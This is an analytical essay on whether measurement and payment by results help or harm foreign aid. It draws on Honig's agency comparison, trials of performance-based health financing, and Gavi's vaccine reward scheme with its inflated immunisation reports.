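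Officials were 31 percentage points more likely to choose a project they could easily change than one they could not change. An allowance of $10,000 a year, compared with none, raised the likelihood by 28 points. Other things being equal, they preferred funding from their own government to funding from USAID or China. But greater freedom had no statistically significant effect on the hours they were willing to work, and neither did a role in setting priorities or a smaller allowance. Only the $10,000 allowance made them willing to work longer on the project and spend less time on government duties.

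The answers concern hypothetical projects and intended hours, so they can't show how much government work goes undone. The experiment also didn't vary targets or reporting. It supports the claim that paying for one task draws effort from another, but not the claim that merely counting a task does. The interviews come a little closer to supporting the second claim. One official said that donor projects had firm deadlines after which the money would be gone, whereas a government assignment could wait until next year. But deadlines and pay usually come together in Uganda, and Nagawa's study can't separate their effects.

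### A comparison of nine agencies

The largest study of the question, *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2019), examines control from headquarters, which is related to measurement but not the same. It starts from the conflict between control and initiative that Aghion and Tirole described. Honig argues that pressure to report numbers leads managers to control field staff more tightly. He expected this to do the most damage in unpredictable countries, where plans go out of date sooner and local knowledge is worth more.

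He gives the example of a youth training project that depends on a friendly minister. A year in, the minister falls out with the prime minister and looks likely to lose his job. A good field officer will notice and start bringing career civil servants onto the project's steering committee. But she can't prove to headquarters that the minister is in trouble. If she needs permission for every change, she may not be able to act in time.

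To test the argument, Honig collected success ratings for 9,312 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Agency staff, the agencies' evaluation offices or outside evaluators had rated each project, and he converted their ratings to a scale from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). He measured unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, which scores countries from 0 to 25 on security, governance, and economic and social development.

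Honig measured autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1 by averaging five indicators from surveys that tracked the promises donors made in the Paris Declaration. Two indicators stand for an agency's security at home: how much of its aid is free of any requirement to buy from the donor country, and how closely its spending matches its forecasts. The other three show how willing it is to give up control: whether it uses the recipient government's financial systems, whether it uses that government's procurement systems, and whether it avoids setting up separate offices to run its projects. Honig had no direct data on how agencies treat their own staff, so he assumed that an agency that trusts recipient governments also trusts its field officers. As a check, he asked 28 aid experts how much freedom each agency's country offices had. Their answers correlated with his scale at 0.73.

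A rating of 4 from Germany's development bank may not mean the same as a 4 from the World Bank. Honig therefore compared each agency's projects only with its other projects. His model is

rating = β₁F + β₂(F × A) + controls + agency effect + country effect + error

where F is the country's fragility and A is the agency's autonomy. The agency effect removes any constant generosity in an agency's ratings. It also removes the direct effect of autonomy, so the model can't show which agency is best. What it can show is whose ratings fall more as countries become more fragile. That depends on β₂, the coefficient on the interaction between fragility and autonomy. If β₂ is positive, ratings fall less at agencies with more autonomy.

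In the simplest version, without controls or a country effect, β₁ is −0.170 and β₂ is 0.205, so one extra point of fragility changes the predicted rating by −0.170 + 0.205A. That change is about −0.055 for the least autonomous agency in the sample (A = 0.56) and about −0.006 for the most autonomous (A = 0.80). In 2014 Armenia scored 7 on the fragility index and Nigeria scored 17. Over those ten points, the predicted rating falls by just over 0.5 for the least autonomous agency and by about 0.06 for the most autonomous.

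### USAID and DFID in South Africa

USAID is not one of the nine agencies, so the argument about it relies on case studies. USAID scores 0.36 for autonomy and ranks 30th of the 33 donors that Honig could score, while DFID ranks second. By one official estimate, Congress specified in advance how to spend nearly three-quarters of the American foreign operations budget. The word "Congress" came up thirteen times in Honig's South African interviews, and "Parliament" only once, when someone was contrasting DFID with USAID.

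The two municipal projects described at the start, in which USAID counted the people it trained and DFID placed resident advisers, show how this pressure reached the field. Michelle Layte, who ran USAID's project towards its end, told Honig they had chosen their indicators "because it was easier to count". The focus on numbers got worse as the project neared its deadline with a target still to meet. The counts were accurate, but people on the team knew the training wasn't working. One trainer said municipal staff sometimes told him they had other priorities, and he had no authority over them.

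USAID eventually placed some advisers in municipalities. By some accounts, South African officials had asked for this after seeing DFID's project do better. But the new advisers had to report the meetings they held and the guidelines they drafted, while DFID's advisers could write about what they thought was changing.

Honig regards South Africa as a hard test for his theory, because it was a fairly predictable country where tight control should have done less harm. But the projects differed in more than their reporting. An adviser who lives in a town for two or three years, as DFID's often did, will probably achieve more than a visiting trainer, whatever either has to count. The interviews show that targets discouraged USAID from changing a method its own staff thought was failing, but not how much better the training would have been without the targets.

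### How much depends on DFID

Honig also estimated the effect of fragility separately for each agency. The table multiplies his estimates by ten to match the difference in fragility between Armenia and Nigeria. The estimates are in standard deviations of each agency's ratings, and for most agencies one standard deviation is roughly one point on the six-point scale.

| Agency | Autonomy | Projects | Change in rating over ten points of fragility |
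|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 0.56 | 586 | −0.25 |
| Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) | 0.59 | 538 | −0.47 |
| World Bank | 0.61 | 3,531 | −0.37 |
| GIZ (German technical aid) | 0.67 | 108 | −0.53 |
| KfW (German development bank) | 0.67 | 1,052 | −0.33 |
| JICA (Japan) | 0.67 | 672 | −0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 0.67 | 999 | −0.67 |
| IFAD (UN agricultural fund) | 0.68 | 31 | −0.18 |
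| DFID | 0.80 | 1,795 | −0.02 |

The study covers thousands of projects but only nine agencies, and much of its result seems to come from one of them, DFID, which has by far the highest autonomy and almost no fall in its ratings. Among the other eight, more autonomy doesn't go with a smaller fall. The European Commission has the least autonomy, but its ratings fell by only about half as much as the model predicts. When Honig reduced his data to one figure per agency, he still found the relationship he expected, but it was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

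Autonomy wasn't assigned at random, so anything else unusual about DFID could explain its flat line. For example, its ratings may have been uninformative. Honig points out that arbitrary ratings would have no relationship with fragility, and DFID's ratings show almost none. A DFID statistician told Valters and Whitty that the department's project reviews were sometimes "almost anecdotal" before the reforms. The flat line could mean that DFID's projects coped well with difficult countries, or that its reviewers often couldn't tell whether they had.

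Honig checked whether biased ratings could explain his result. The result isn't affected if all ratings are inflated by the same amount, and it hardly changed when he controlled for who had done the rating. He also read the files of about a dozen World Bank projects and rated them himself without knowing the official scores. His ratings were never more than one point from the official ones. That is reassuring about large errors, but it isn't a very precise check on an effect of half a point.

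The result also weakened in a stricter comparison, where Honig added effects for the country and for 222 narrow sectors. β₂ fell to 0.107 and was only marginally significant. On those estimates, the predicted fall between Armenia and Nigeria is about 0.27 points for the least autonomous agency and 0.01 for the most autonomous. The gap between the two agencies is in the same direction as before, but about half as large.

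Even a firmer result would be about autonomy rather than measurement. None of the five indicators of autonomy records how many targets an agency set or what it counted. DFID ranked second for autonomy during the years when it was adopting yearly milestones and standard indicators, so an agency can evidently have a lot of autonomy and still measure a lot. Honig found no sign that less autonomous agencies avoided fragile countries, but he didn't test whether they preferred sectors where results are easy to count. His ratings also omit the ten least autonomous donors, including USAID. If measurement does the most damage where legislators are most suspicious, he may have underestimated that damage.

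### Would better hiring do more?

Giving field staff more freedom helps only if they use it well. *Choices, choices*, a response by the International Growth Centre (a research organisation) to Honig's 2018 book, accepts that political pressure leads agencies to measure too much, but argues that agencies should first recruit better people. Staff may not share the agency's aims or may make mistakes, and loose control makes corruption easier.

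Some evidence suggests that recruitment can be improved. In Zambia, job adverts for community health workers that emphasised career prospects attracted more qualified applicants than adverts that emphasised helping others. The recruits were no less public-spirited and delivered health services more effectively. In an experiment with Indonesian students who planned to join the public sector, performance pay increased effort only among those who were less public-spirited than average. For the others, a fixed wage based on ability worked just as well. The IGC response also cites evidence that rewarding teachers for attendance improved pupils' learning, so incentives can work even where the final goal is hard to measure.

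This is a good argument for careful hiring, but it leaves open how to manage people once they are hired. Some people on USAID's team in South Africa could see that the training was failing, but they still had a target to meet. Honig's data also can't separate the effects of autonomy from those of staff quality. If DFID recruited unusually capable staff, and capable staff matter most in fragile countries, its ratings would hold up there even if autonomy made no difference.

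Even an agency that recruits well and trusts its staff's judgement has to persuade legislators that it spends money well. The IGC response notes that it is hard to measure results for that purpose without staff starting to work towards the measure.

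## Did paying for results produce better results?

A donor that pays only for results can, in principle, stop supervising how people do the work. Legislators would get verified numbers, and people in the field would have the freedom that Honig found missing at USAID. Most published studies find that the results donors paid for improved. But the schemes usually brought extra money too, and in trials where comparison clinics received money without conditions, they often did about as well. There is little sign that paying for results led to new ways of working.

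### The Cash on Delivery proposal

The best-known version of the idea is Cash on Delivery aid, which Nancy Birdsall and William Savedoff developed at the Center for Global Development. A donor and a government agree on a goal and a fixed payment for each unit of progress. In the center's example, the donor pays $200 for each additional child who takes a standardised test at the end of primary school. If 10,000 more children take the test, the government receives $2 million, whether it built schools, abolished fees or served free lunches. A third party checks the number before the donor pays. The contract, the progress and the payment are public so that citizens can hold their government to account.

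Birdsall and Savedoff put less weight on the bonus than one might expect. In a passage Clist quotes, they recommend the approach because "it creates a better relationship between funders and recipients". A government that no longer had to follow a donor's plan could experiment and learn from each payment whether its latest method was working.

### Eight British programmes

DFID was the keenest user of payment by results. Clist reviewed the evidence on eight programmes that DFID had funded wholly or partly. They cost about £1.7 billion in total, more than half of which was for the vaccine fund Gavi. He found about the same range of success and failure as in other aid.

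In rural Pakistan, DFID paid non-governmental organisations (NGOs) according to how many reproductive health services they provided. The programme was meeting its targets, and a mid-term review was encouraging. Independent evaluators then found that, on most indicators, the programme's areas had done no better than control areas or had done worse. This surprised DFID, which could tell from its own figures that services had increased, but not whether they would have increased without the programme.

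In northern Uganda, health facilities that DFID paid by results achieved 50 per cent of the available performance points, against 20 per cent in a nearby region with conventional funding. This comparison is unusually useful because both regions received aid and were meant to differ mainly in the method of payment. But the regions were not randomly assigned, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

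In Nepal, organisations that trained young people earned a payment if their trainees were in work three and six months later. The programme raised non-farm employment by 15 to 16 percentage points, and average monthly income rose by about $12 from a base of about $17. The organisations earned more for helping disadvantaged trainees, and evaluators saw no obvious sign that they had picked the people who were easiest to place. However, the evaluators compared the whole programme with no programme, so they could not tell how many trainees would have found work if the same organisations had received an ordinary grant.

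National governments responded least. According to the Center for Global Development's *Outcome-Based Aid*, DFID and Ethiopia were the first to adopt a programme inspired by Cash on Delivery, in 2010. It paid the government for additional students who sat and passed exams, much like DFID's programme in Rwanda. Evaluators could not attribute improvements in either country to the payments. The sums seemed small to the governments, the agreements were short, and Rwanda already wanted to increase enrolment. *Payment by Results in Aid* (Dijkstra 2023), a review for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, reports that many regional officials and head teachers in Ethiopia did not know about the scheme. Gavi's performance payments mostly rewarded countries that were already vaccinating more than 90 per cent of children.

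These eight programmes may not be typical. Clist could only include programmes that someone had evaluated, and he had no robust evidence on a malaria programme in Tanzania that DFID had ended after suspicions of fraud.

### More focus and more caution

Of the eight, the Girls' Education Challenge is the best test of whether paying for results encourages people to try new things. It funded 37 projects in 18 countries, all led by NGOs. In 15 of them, between 10 and 20 per cent of the budget depended on results, mostly how much girls learned and how often they attended. An NGO that missed its targets would lose this money, and one that exceeded them could earn a bonus.

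The NGOs took the financial incentive seriously, and some described the programme's emphasis on measuring learning as a "step change". But one called the possibility of losing money a "sword hanging over our heads", and those interviewed generally thought that payment by results did not encourage innovation and more likely made organisations avoid risk. The NGOs had taken on more of the risk of failure and were supposed to get more freedom in return, but they gained little of it because DFID kept many of its usual controls. They still needed approval to change their milestones, outputs or budgets, and some found the process too slow to be worth using.

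The Health Results Innovation Trust Fund, which the World Bank runs with British and Norwegian money, mostly pays clinics and their staff for the number or quality of procedures. Evaluations in Argentina, Afghanistan, Cameroon, Zambia and Zimbabwe found that clinics gained more control over their own affairs. But this helped little when the donor had misunderstood the problem. In Afghanistan, the scheme rewarded clinics for providing more care, but its design took too little account of whether patients would come. Such a mistake is hard to correct once the contract has started, because clinics need to know in advance what they will earn.

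Supporters of Cash on Delivery can reply that nobody has tried it properly. Clist agrees that none of the eight programmes combined a good measure, a long contract and real freedom for the recipient. But he considers the reply naive, because in any kind of aid, donors find it hard to commit money for long periods or withhold it from poor performers. He is probably right about most donors, but his evidence cannot show whether the idea would work for a donor that could do both.

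### The harms that were hard to find

Critics expected payment by results to make staff cheat, neglect unrewarded work or choose the easiest people to help. Clist looked for examples and found few clear ones. The best evidence comes from Zimbabwe, where researchers examined services that earned clinics no bonus and found that none of them had declined. Staff in the Girls' Education Challenge said the payments created pressure, sometimes from their own head offices, to favour the short term, but denied that their projects had given in to it.

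This counts against the view that rewarding a measure usually damages everything else. But it fits the multitask model if a clinic's tasks support each other, since a mother who comes to give birth can also have her older child vaccinated. The rewards were also often modest. In one Nigerian scheme, bonuses added about 10 to 20 per cent to health workers' salaries.

But harm could have gone unseen for several reasons. Zimbabwe's scheme had little effect even on the services it rewarded, so its staff may have had little reason to neglect the others. Nigeria's scheme paid for the 20 most common primary care services, partly to prevent neglect, which left researchers few unrewarded services to check. Many evaluators recorded only the measure that earned money. And an NGO whose funding depends on results is unlikely to volunteer that it has neglected something.

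Researchers who looked for harm sometimes found it. Dijkstra describes a 2021 review in which Singh and colleagues examined 117 studies of performance pay in health. Seven studies reported negative effects on unrewarded activities, and seven reported gaming or misreporting. Many of the other studies did not investigate these problems, so the counts don't measure how common they are.

One of the worst results came from a randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Health workers who were paid per service tried harder to attract patients and lowered their fees, yet fewer people used the rewarded services and newborns' health got worse. Patients apparently took the lower fees as a sign of poor quality. The clinics lost income, and staff became less satisfied with their jobs. The workers were doing what the scheme encouraged, so gaming does not explain these results.

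If these schemes normally caused large-scale neglect, someone would probably have noticed, but smaller distortions could be common without appearing in most evaluations.

### Separating the money from the incentive

Suppose a clinic earns $10,000 in bonuses and delivers more babies than before. Its staff may have worked harder to earn the bonus, or spent the money on drugs and a cleaner delivery room. Researchers can't tell which by comparing the clinic only with clinics that received nothing. They also need a group of clinics that receive the same amount without conditions. *Results-based financing in health* (McIsaac, Kutzin and colleagues, 2018), an editorial by World Health Organization staff, points out that most trials have no such group.

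In *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia*, Zeng, Shepard and colleagues (2018) analysed a trial that randomly divided 30 Zambian districts into three groups. In the incentive districts, clinics earned a fee for each of nine services, from $0.20 for a consultation to $6.40 for a delivery with a skilled attendant, and part of their income depended on quality. Clinics in the second group received money for running costs regardless of their results, and the control group received nothing extra.

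After about two years, the share of births in health facilities had risen by 12.8 percentage points more in the incentive districts than in the control districts, and by 17.5 points more in the districts with unconditional money than in the control districts. The districts with unconditional money had started with the lowest share, 56 per cent, so they had the most room to improve. Use of injectable contraceptives rose much more with the incentive, from 6.5 to 34 per cent, than with unconditional money, from 9.9 to 15.6 per cent.

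*Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) studied a larger trial in Nigeria, with 52 districts and more than 9 million people. Every clinic received money in its own bank account, freedom to decide how to spend it, and closer supervision. Roughly half the districts also received payments for the quantity and quality of their services, which gave them twice as much funding as the other districts.

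The table shows how much more, or less, each service improved in the incentive districts than in the districts that received unconditional money. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and a dash means the comparison was not reported.

| Difference in percentage points | Zambia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Births in a health facility | −4.9 | +10.1* |
| Antenatal care | −1.5 | −2.5 |
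| Postnatal care | −5.1 | – |
| Contraception (injectable only in Zambia) | +21.8* | +2.1 |
| Vaccine that covers diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | −1.0 | −6.0 |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* type b vaccine | +18.6* | – |
| Young children sleeping under treated bed nets | – | −5.6 |

The services that clearly improved under the incentive differed between the two countries. In Nigeria, the incentive was associated with many more births in health facilities, but the clinics that received it also got twice as much money as the unconditional group, so the trial can't separate the effect of the incentive from that of the extra money. For the other services, doubling the money and adding an incentive produced no clear gain. Vaccination even appeared to improve more in the unconditional group, although that group started well behind and was still behind at the end.

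Both Nigerian groups improved more on most measures of quality of care than similar districts in neighbouring states did. Khanna and colleagues selected those districts by matching rather than at random, so this result is less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of payment.

The source of the data may matter as well. Sato and Belel (2020), in *Effect of performance-based financing on health service delivery*, used clinics' own monthly reports from Adamawa, one of the three Nigerian states. They found that the incentive increased most of the services they counted, a more favourable result than that of the household surveys for the three states together. Adamawa may have done unusually well, but clinics paid for each service also have more reason to record every one.

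Cameroon's trial allowed a cleaner comparison, because the clinics with unconditional money received as much as those with incentives. A third group received only closer supervision, and a control group received neither money nor supervision. De Walque, Robyn and colleagues found in *Looking into the performance-based financing black box* that supervision without money had no significant effect. For many of the outcomes that improved with incentives, the improvement was not significantly different in clinics with unconditional money. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the money, though the incentive may also have had some effect.

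### Was the incentive worth its cost?

An incentive scheme can produce better results than unconditional money and still be a worse use of a small budget. Zeng and colleagues used a model to convert changes in coverage and quality in Zambia into deaths avoided. They estimated that, compared with the control districts, the incentive scheme saved 641 lives and unconditional money saved 362. But the incentive scheme cost $9.21 per person, while unconditional money cost $2.66. Only about half of the two programmes' combined spending reached clinics, and much of the rest paid for administration, training and checking results.

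They then expressed the benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. Compared with doing nothing extra, the incentive scheme cost $809 per QALY and unconditional money cost $413. Both were well below the $2,639 they took as the limit for good value in Zambia. A ministry with little money would therefore do better to start with unconditional grants. One that could afford more might still choose the incentive, because each additional QALY over the unconditional scheme cost $1,324, which is also below the limit.

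This calculation favours unconditional money less than it appears to. The clinics with unconditional funding received only 56 per cent as much as those with incentives, because the payments were smaller than planned. Nobody knows whether they would have used the full amount equally well. But clinics in the incentive group spent nearly half their money on staff bonuses, so both groups had similar sums left for drugs, repairs and other running costs.

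The best evidence for the incentive itself comes from El Salvador. Under the Salud Mesoamérica Initiative, which worked in some of Central America's poorest areas, a government that met its health targets received a 25 per cent bonus to spend on health as it wished. Dijkstra reports that, compared with municipalities that relied on national funding, preventive care for mothers and children rose by 42 per cent in municipalities with the incentive and by 20 per cent in those with conventional aid. Other health services also increased in the incentive municipalities.

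The Salvadoran government achieved this by adding staff and facilities, not by getting existing staff to work harder. A large reward can therefore change what a government does, even though DFID's smaller rewards in Ethiopia and Rwanda apparently had no such effect. But the initiative also gave governments technical help and a say in choosing the targets, and evaluators think competition between neighbouring countries contributed to its success.

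### Why reviews reach different verdicts

Duvendack extracted 113 estimates from studies of payment by results in health. Of these, 94 were positive, 53 of them statistically significant, and only nine were significantly negative. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the count gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one, and most of the studies compared a scheme with no scheme. In a cover note to an earlier version, DFID's *Semi-systematic review to understand Payments-by-Results mechanisms in developing countries*, officials accepted that future evaluations should ideally compare payment by results with other ways of paying for the same results.

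Dijkstra summarises a 2021 review by Diaconu and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research. The review covered 59 studies. It found that paying for performance may slightly improve health and the quality of services compared with standard care, but made little or no difference to health compared with other interventions. Diaconu and colleagues had low confidence in most of this evidence.

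Researchers also disagree about whether weak studies make the schemes look better than they are. Duvendack found that the weaker studies in her review were no more likely to report success than the stronger ones. An earlier review by Ogundeji and colleagues, which included rich countries, found that less rigorous studies were 24 times as likely as randomised trials to report a positive effect.

Dijkstra's own review covers 48 sources and several sectors. She thinks payment by results has most to offer when a donor wants private companies to supply poor people with something tangible, such as electricity or clean water. These companies might not serve poor customers otherwise, and an inspector can check whether a household has a working connection. But she notes researchers often don't know whether such schemes have side effects or cost less than the alternatives. She suspects donors in health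 and education have adopted payment by results more because they need to show results at home than because it makes aid work better.

### Payment by results after USAID and DFID

Britain merged DFID into its foreign ministry in 2020, and the United States closed USAID in 2025, moving what remained of its work to the State Department. In 2016 DFID was running 19 programmes with some payment by results. They were worth £2.2 billion over several years, and about 30 per cent of that money depended on results. In 2022 Britain was still helping to fund a World Bank partnership that subsidises basic services for poor people and pays after suppliers deliver them. The partnership listed 58 projects, some already finished.

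USAID supported a World Bank fund for paying by results in education. The United States also set up the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a separate aid agency that funds only countries that meet strict criteria. This rewards governments for how they already perform. In 2015 the corporation's head promised to also pilot Cash on Delivery, which pays for each additional result.

The World Bank's main instrument of this kind is Program-for-Results, which releases money when governments meet agreed indicators. These indicators can be far from the final goal. Dijkstra describes an evaluation of the bank's education programmes in Tanzania, Nepal and Mozambique. In Tanzania, 9 per cent of the possible payments depended on how much children learned. In Nepal it was 0.1 per cent, although the programme had 84 indicators. When countries missed their targets, donors often carried the money over, redesigned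 the programme or interpreted the targets more generously, apparently to keep the money flowing.

Donors have much less rigorous evidence on schools than on clinics. A trial in primary schools in Cameroon was designed to help fill that gap. It aims to separate the effect of performance incentives from that of the other support the schools receive. The AEA RCT Registry's *Performance-Based Financing for Education in Cameroon* lists the trial as running from February 2024 to July 2025.

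## Did the figures stay accurate once money depended on them?

If a donor pays according to clinics' reports, differences between those reports and household surveys, like the one in Adamawa, Nigeria, cost it money. The best-studied case is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which from 2000 offered governments $20 for each additional child they reported immunising. Reported coverage then rose much faster than coverage in household surveys. The payments probably contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much because the surveys also have serious errors.

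### Two ways to count vaccinated children

Gavi paid for children who had received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). Governments measured this with administrative counts, in which clinics tally the doses they give, district offices add up the tallies, and the ministry divides the total by its estimate of the number of infants.

The number of doses and the number of infants can both be wrong. Clinics may count a child twice, count doses that nobody injected, or make doses up, and private clinics may not report at all. The number of infants may come from an old census. *Immunization dropout rate and data quality among children 12–23 months of age* reports that clinics in Techiman, a municipality in Ghana, recorded 10,677 tuberculosis vaccinations in 2015 for a target population of 6,630 children, an impossible coverage of 161 per cent.

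In a household survey, interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask to see each child's vaccination card. If there is no card, they ask the child's caretaker, who has no reason to exaggerate but can easily lose count of three doses of the same vaccine. In *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage*, Pond, Bekele and colleagues (2021) compared caretakers' recall with clinic records for 595 children who had no card at home but appeared in a nearby clinic's register. The registers showed that 77.6 per cent of these children had received the third dose, while caretakers reported it for only 47.4 per cent. The registers may contain errors too, but a gap of 30 points suggests that many caretakers had forgotten doses.

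Surveys can also understate coverage by a smaller amount. *Coverage and timeliness of vaccination and the validity of routine estimates* compared survey and administrative figures with a registry covering everyone in one Kenyan area. The national household survey understated coverage of three-dose vaccines by 4 to 7 per cent, while most of the administrative figures were accurate. A gap between the two sources therefore doesn't show that anyone cheated, though a gap that widens when a donor starts to pay is more suspicious.

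### What an inflated count costs

In an invented country with a million infants, reported vaccine coverage rises by 15 percentage points, but true coverage rises by only 5. The ministry reports 150,000 additional children vaccinated, and Gavi pays $20 for each, or $3 million. Since only 50,000 additional children have received the vaccine, Gavi has paid $60 for each of them. If a $500,000 survey had revealed the true figure, Gavi would have paid $1 million for the vaccinations and saved $1.5 million after the cost of the survey.

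The payment also rewards inventing vaccinations more than giving them. If it costs $25 to vaccinate a child in a remote village, the government loses $5 on each real vaccination there and gains $20 on each invented one.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) used surveys to estimate DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. In the 51 countries that had received Gavi's payments, official reports implied 13.9 million additional immunised children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 million to 9.2 million. At $20 per additional child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million based on the survey estimate, but it had paid $290 million, or about $39 per child.

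The exaggeration varied a lot between countries. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries reported at least four times the increase that the surveys showed, ten reported more than double, and 23 exaggerated by less. Eight reported too small an increase. The other four were apparently Armenia, Somalia, Zimbabwe and Myanmar, which had immunised no additional children, according to CTV News' *Dozens of nations exaggerate vaccine figures*.

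To test whether the payments were responsible, Lim and colleagues studied the gap between official and survey coverage. In simplified form, their model is

gap = β × (Gavi payments in place) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect removes anything that made a country's records permanently unreliable, and the year effect removes anything that changed everywhere at once. β was positive and statistically significant, so the gaps grew when the payments began. But Gavi didn't choose countries at random, so something else that changed in those countries at the same time could explain part of the result. Stephen Lim said the researchers didn't know exactly why the gaps were so large. He suggested the causes might be incorrect or incomplete records, or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

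Official figures were also well above survey figures during the Universal Childhood Immunisation campaign, which began before Gavi existed. Inflated figures can evidently accompany targets even when no donor pays per child immunised.

### Was the overpayment real?

Gavi disputed the estimate in its *Immunisation services support ISS update*. It objected that the researchers had included too many countries, two of which had never received a reward, and had mixed rewards with earlier investment grants. These are good reasons to doubt the exact sum of $140 million. Gavi also complained that the researchers had relied on modelled data, which is fair, and that they had ignored the uncertainty in their models. But Lim and colleagues published a range for the correct payment, $115 million to $184 million, and even its upper end is far below $290 million.

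The Center for Global Development's *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) made a similar criticism of the modelling and asked whether simply comparing the observed figures would have given the same answer. It also pointed out that greed can't explain why eight governments under-reported and so gave up money. Ruth Levine, also at the Center for Global Development, thought the true figure usually lay between the two sources, but that official figures were still too favourable.

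Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, later made a simpler comparison. For DTP3, which Gavi's scheme rewarded, and measles vaccine, which it did not, they divided the coverage reported by the World Health Organization (WHO) by the coverage in household surveys. The DTP3 ratio rose after the payments began, while the measles ratio stayed constant (Center for Global Development, *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa*). If record-keeping in general had deteriorated, both ratios should have risen. They estimated that the payments led 41 African countries to overstate DTP3 coverage by 5 per cent (Center for Global Development, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*).

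Measles is an imperfect comparison, however. A child needed three doses to count for DTP3 but only one for measles, and the household survey in the Kenyan area was accurate for measles but missed third doses. Pond and colleagues think recall may get worse as vaccination schedules become more complicated. If so, surveys may have missed more third doses over time, which would raise the DTP3 ratio even if clinics reported honestly. The third dose of polio vaccine would have been a better comparison.

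### Ethiopia's conflicting surveys

In Ethiopia, survey estimates differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the government's figures. Three times, the country had a Demographic and Health Survey (DHS), the standard international household survey, and then a separate immunisation survey covering children born about a year later. The table shows Pond and colleagues' figures for DTP3 coverage, in per cent.

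| Year | Administrative count | DHS | Immunisation survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 40 | 21 | – |
| 2000 | 42 | – | 56 |
| 2004 | 66 | 32 | – |
| 2005 | 69 | – | 66 |
| 2010 | 86 | 36 | – |
| 2011 | 87 | – | 60 |

The immunisation surveys found written records for many more children, which may be why their figures are so much higher. But the first two of these surveys did not select households strictly at random, so they aren't clearly more reliable. Nobody can say with confidence what Ethiopia's coverage was in any of these years.

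Gavi was paying for increases, though, and the surveys agree more closely on those. Over 11 years, coverage rose by 15 points in the DHS and 4 points in the immunisation surveys, but by about 45 points in the administrative count. A survey that misses a similar share of children each time will get the level badly wrong but the trend roughly right, so survey error can't easily explain why the administrative count rose so much more.

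The immunisation survey for 2005 nearly matched Ethiopia's administrative count, so experts from WHO and UNICEF concluded that the administrative figures were now reliable and accepted them until the next survey six years later. During that time, Gavi awarded Ethiopia $13.96 million for reported increases. A single reassuring check can thus do harm if people stop checking afterwards.

Staff had motives for false reports besides Gavi's money. In 2017, researchers interviewed 106 Ethiopian immunisation officials, and people in every region mentioned staff who reported falsely to gain recognition or promotion. Many of these officials distrusted the Demographic and Health Survey and preferred the administrative figures because those figures covered every locality.

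### A comparison of 71 surveys

*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) found no sign that DTP3 figures were unusually inflated. The study matched 71 national surveys with administrative figures for the same groups of children, from 2009 to 2013. Administrative DTP3 coverage was typically 27 percentage points higher than survey coverage. For the four other vaccines or doses examined, the gap was between 26 and 30 points. Countries eligible for Gavi's support had larger gaps than other countries, but again the DTP3 gap was similar to those for the other vaccines or doses.

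The study counted only doses that interviewers could confirm from a card, so a vaccinated child whose family had lost the card counted as unvaccinated. This makes all the gaps too large. It also lowers survey coverage more for vaccines that more children receive, which could hide a difference of a few points between vaccines.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind couldn't refute a before-and-after finding. Suppose a ministry used to overstate measles coverage by 10 points and DTP3 coverage by 5, and payments then led it to overstate DTP3 by 10 as well. A researcher who arrived afterwards would find both overstated equally and miss the change. Dolan and MacNeil's data also begin after Lim and colleagues had publicised the problem, and Gavi had abandoned the original scheme by 2014.

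If official figures for unrewarded vaccines were just as far above the surveys as those for rewarded ones, most of the gap in those years must have come from other causes, such as poor population estimates, careless records and lost cards. The evidence from before and after the payments began is still the better guide to whether the payments changed reporting, and it suggests that they did, adding to a larger problem that already existed.

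Vaccination still appears to have improved despite the inflated reports. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys and estimated that the alliance raised DTP coverage in eligible countries by 8 percentage points and measles coverage by 11 points, although the scheme did not reward measles coverage. Those estimates cover all of Gavi's support, including the vaccines it supplied. The evidence that the payments themselves helped is weaker. *Effect of the Global Alliance for Vaccines and Immunisation* (2006) found that they raised coverage in countries that had started at 65 per cent or less, but it relied on official figures, which the payments may have inflated, and on WHO and UNICEF estimates that drew on those figures.

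### How Gavi changed its checks

From the start of the scheme, Gavi sent auditors to compare reported doses with clinics' records. An analysis of these audits, cited by Pond and colleagues, found that in 20 of 47 countries at least a fifth of the reported doses had no supporting record. The audits may have helped, since reporting improved in nine countries that had two audits between 2002 and 2005, according to *Performance Based Reward for Immunization*. But auditors who compare reports with clinics' records will miss a false entry that appears in both.

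After the 2008 study, Gavi suspended the payments while a group of experts reviewed the evidence. According to Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS*, the experts wanted WHO and UNICEF to use all available data more openly in their estimates. They also recommended basing rewards partly on the proportion of children immunised as well as the number. When a population grows, the number rises even if coverage doesn't. For example, if a country's infant population grew from 1 million to 1.05 million and coverage stayed at 60 per cent, it would immunise 30,000 more children and earn $600,000 under the old rule.

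Gavi decided to resume payments in spring 2009, although the researchers who did the study said Gavi had not addressed their main finding (*GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered*, Development Today, 2009). In 2014, Gavi introduced stricter rules for a newer kind of performance payment. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) reports that countries needed two household surveys every five years and an independent way to assess their administrative data, and had to explain any discrepancy of more than 5 per cent between estimates.

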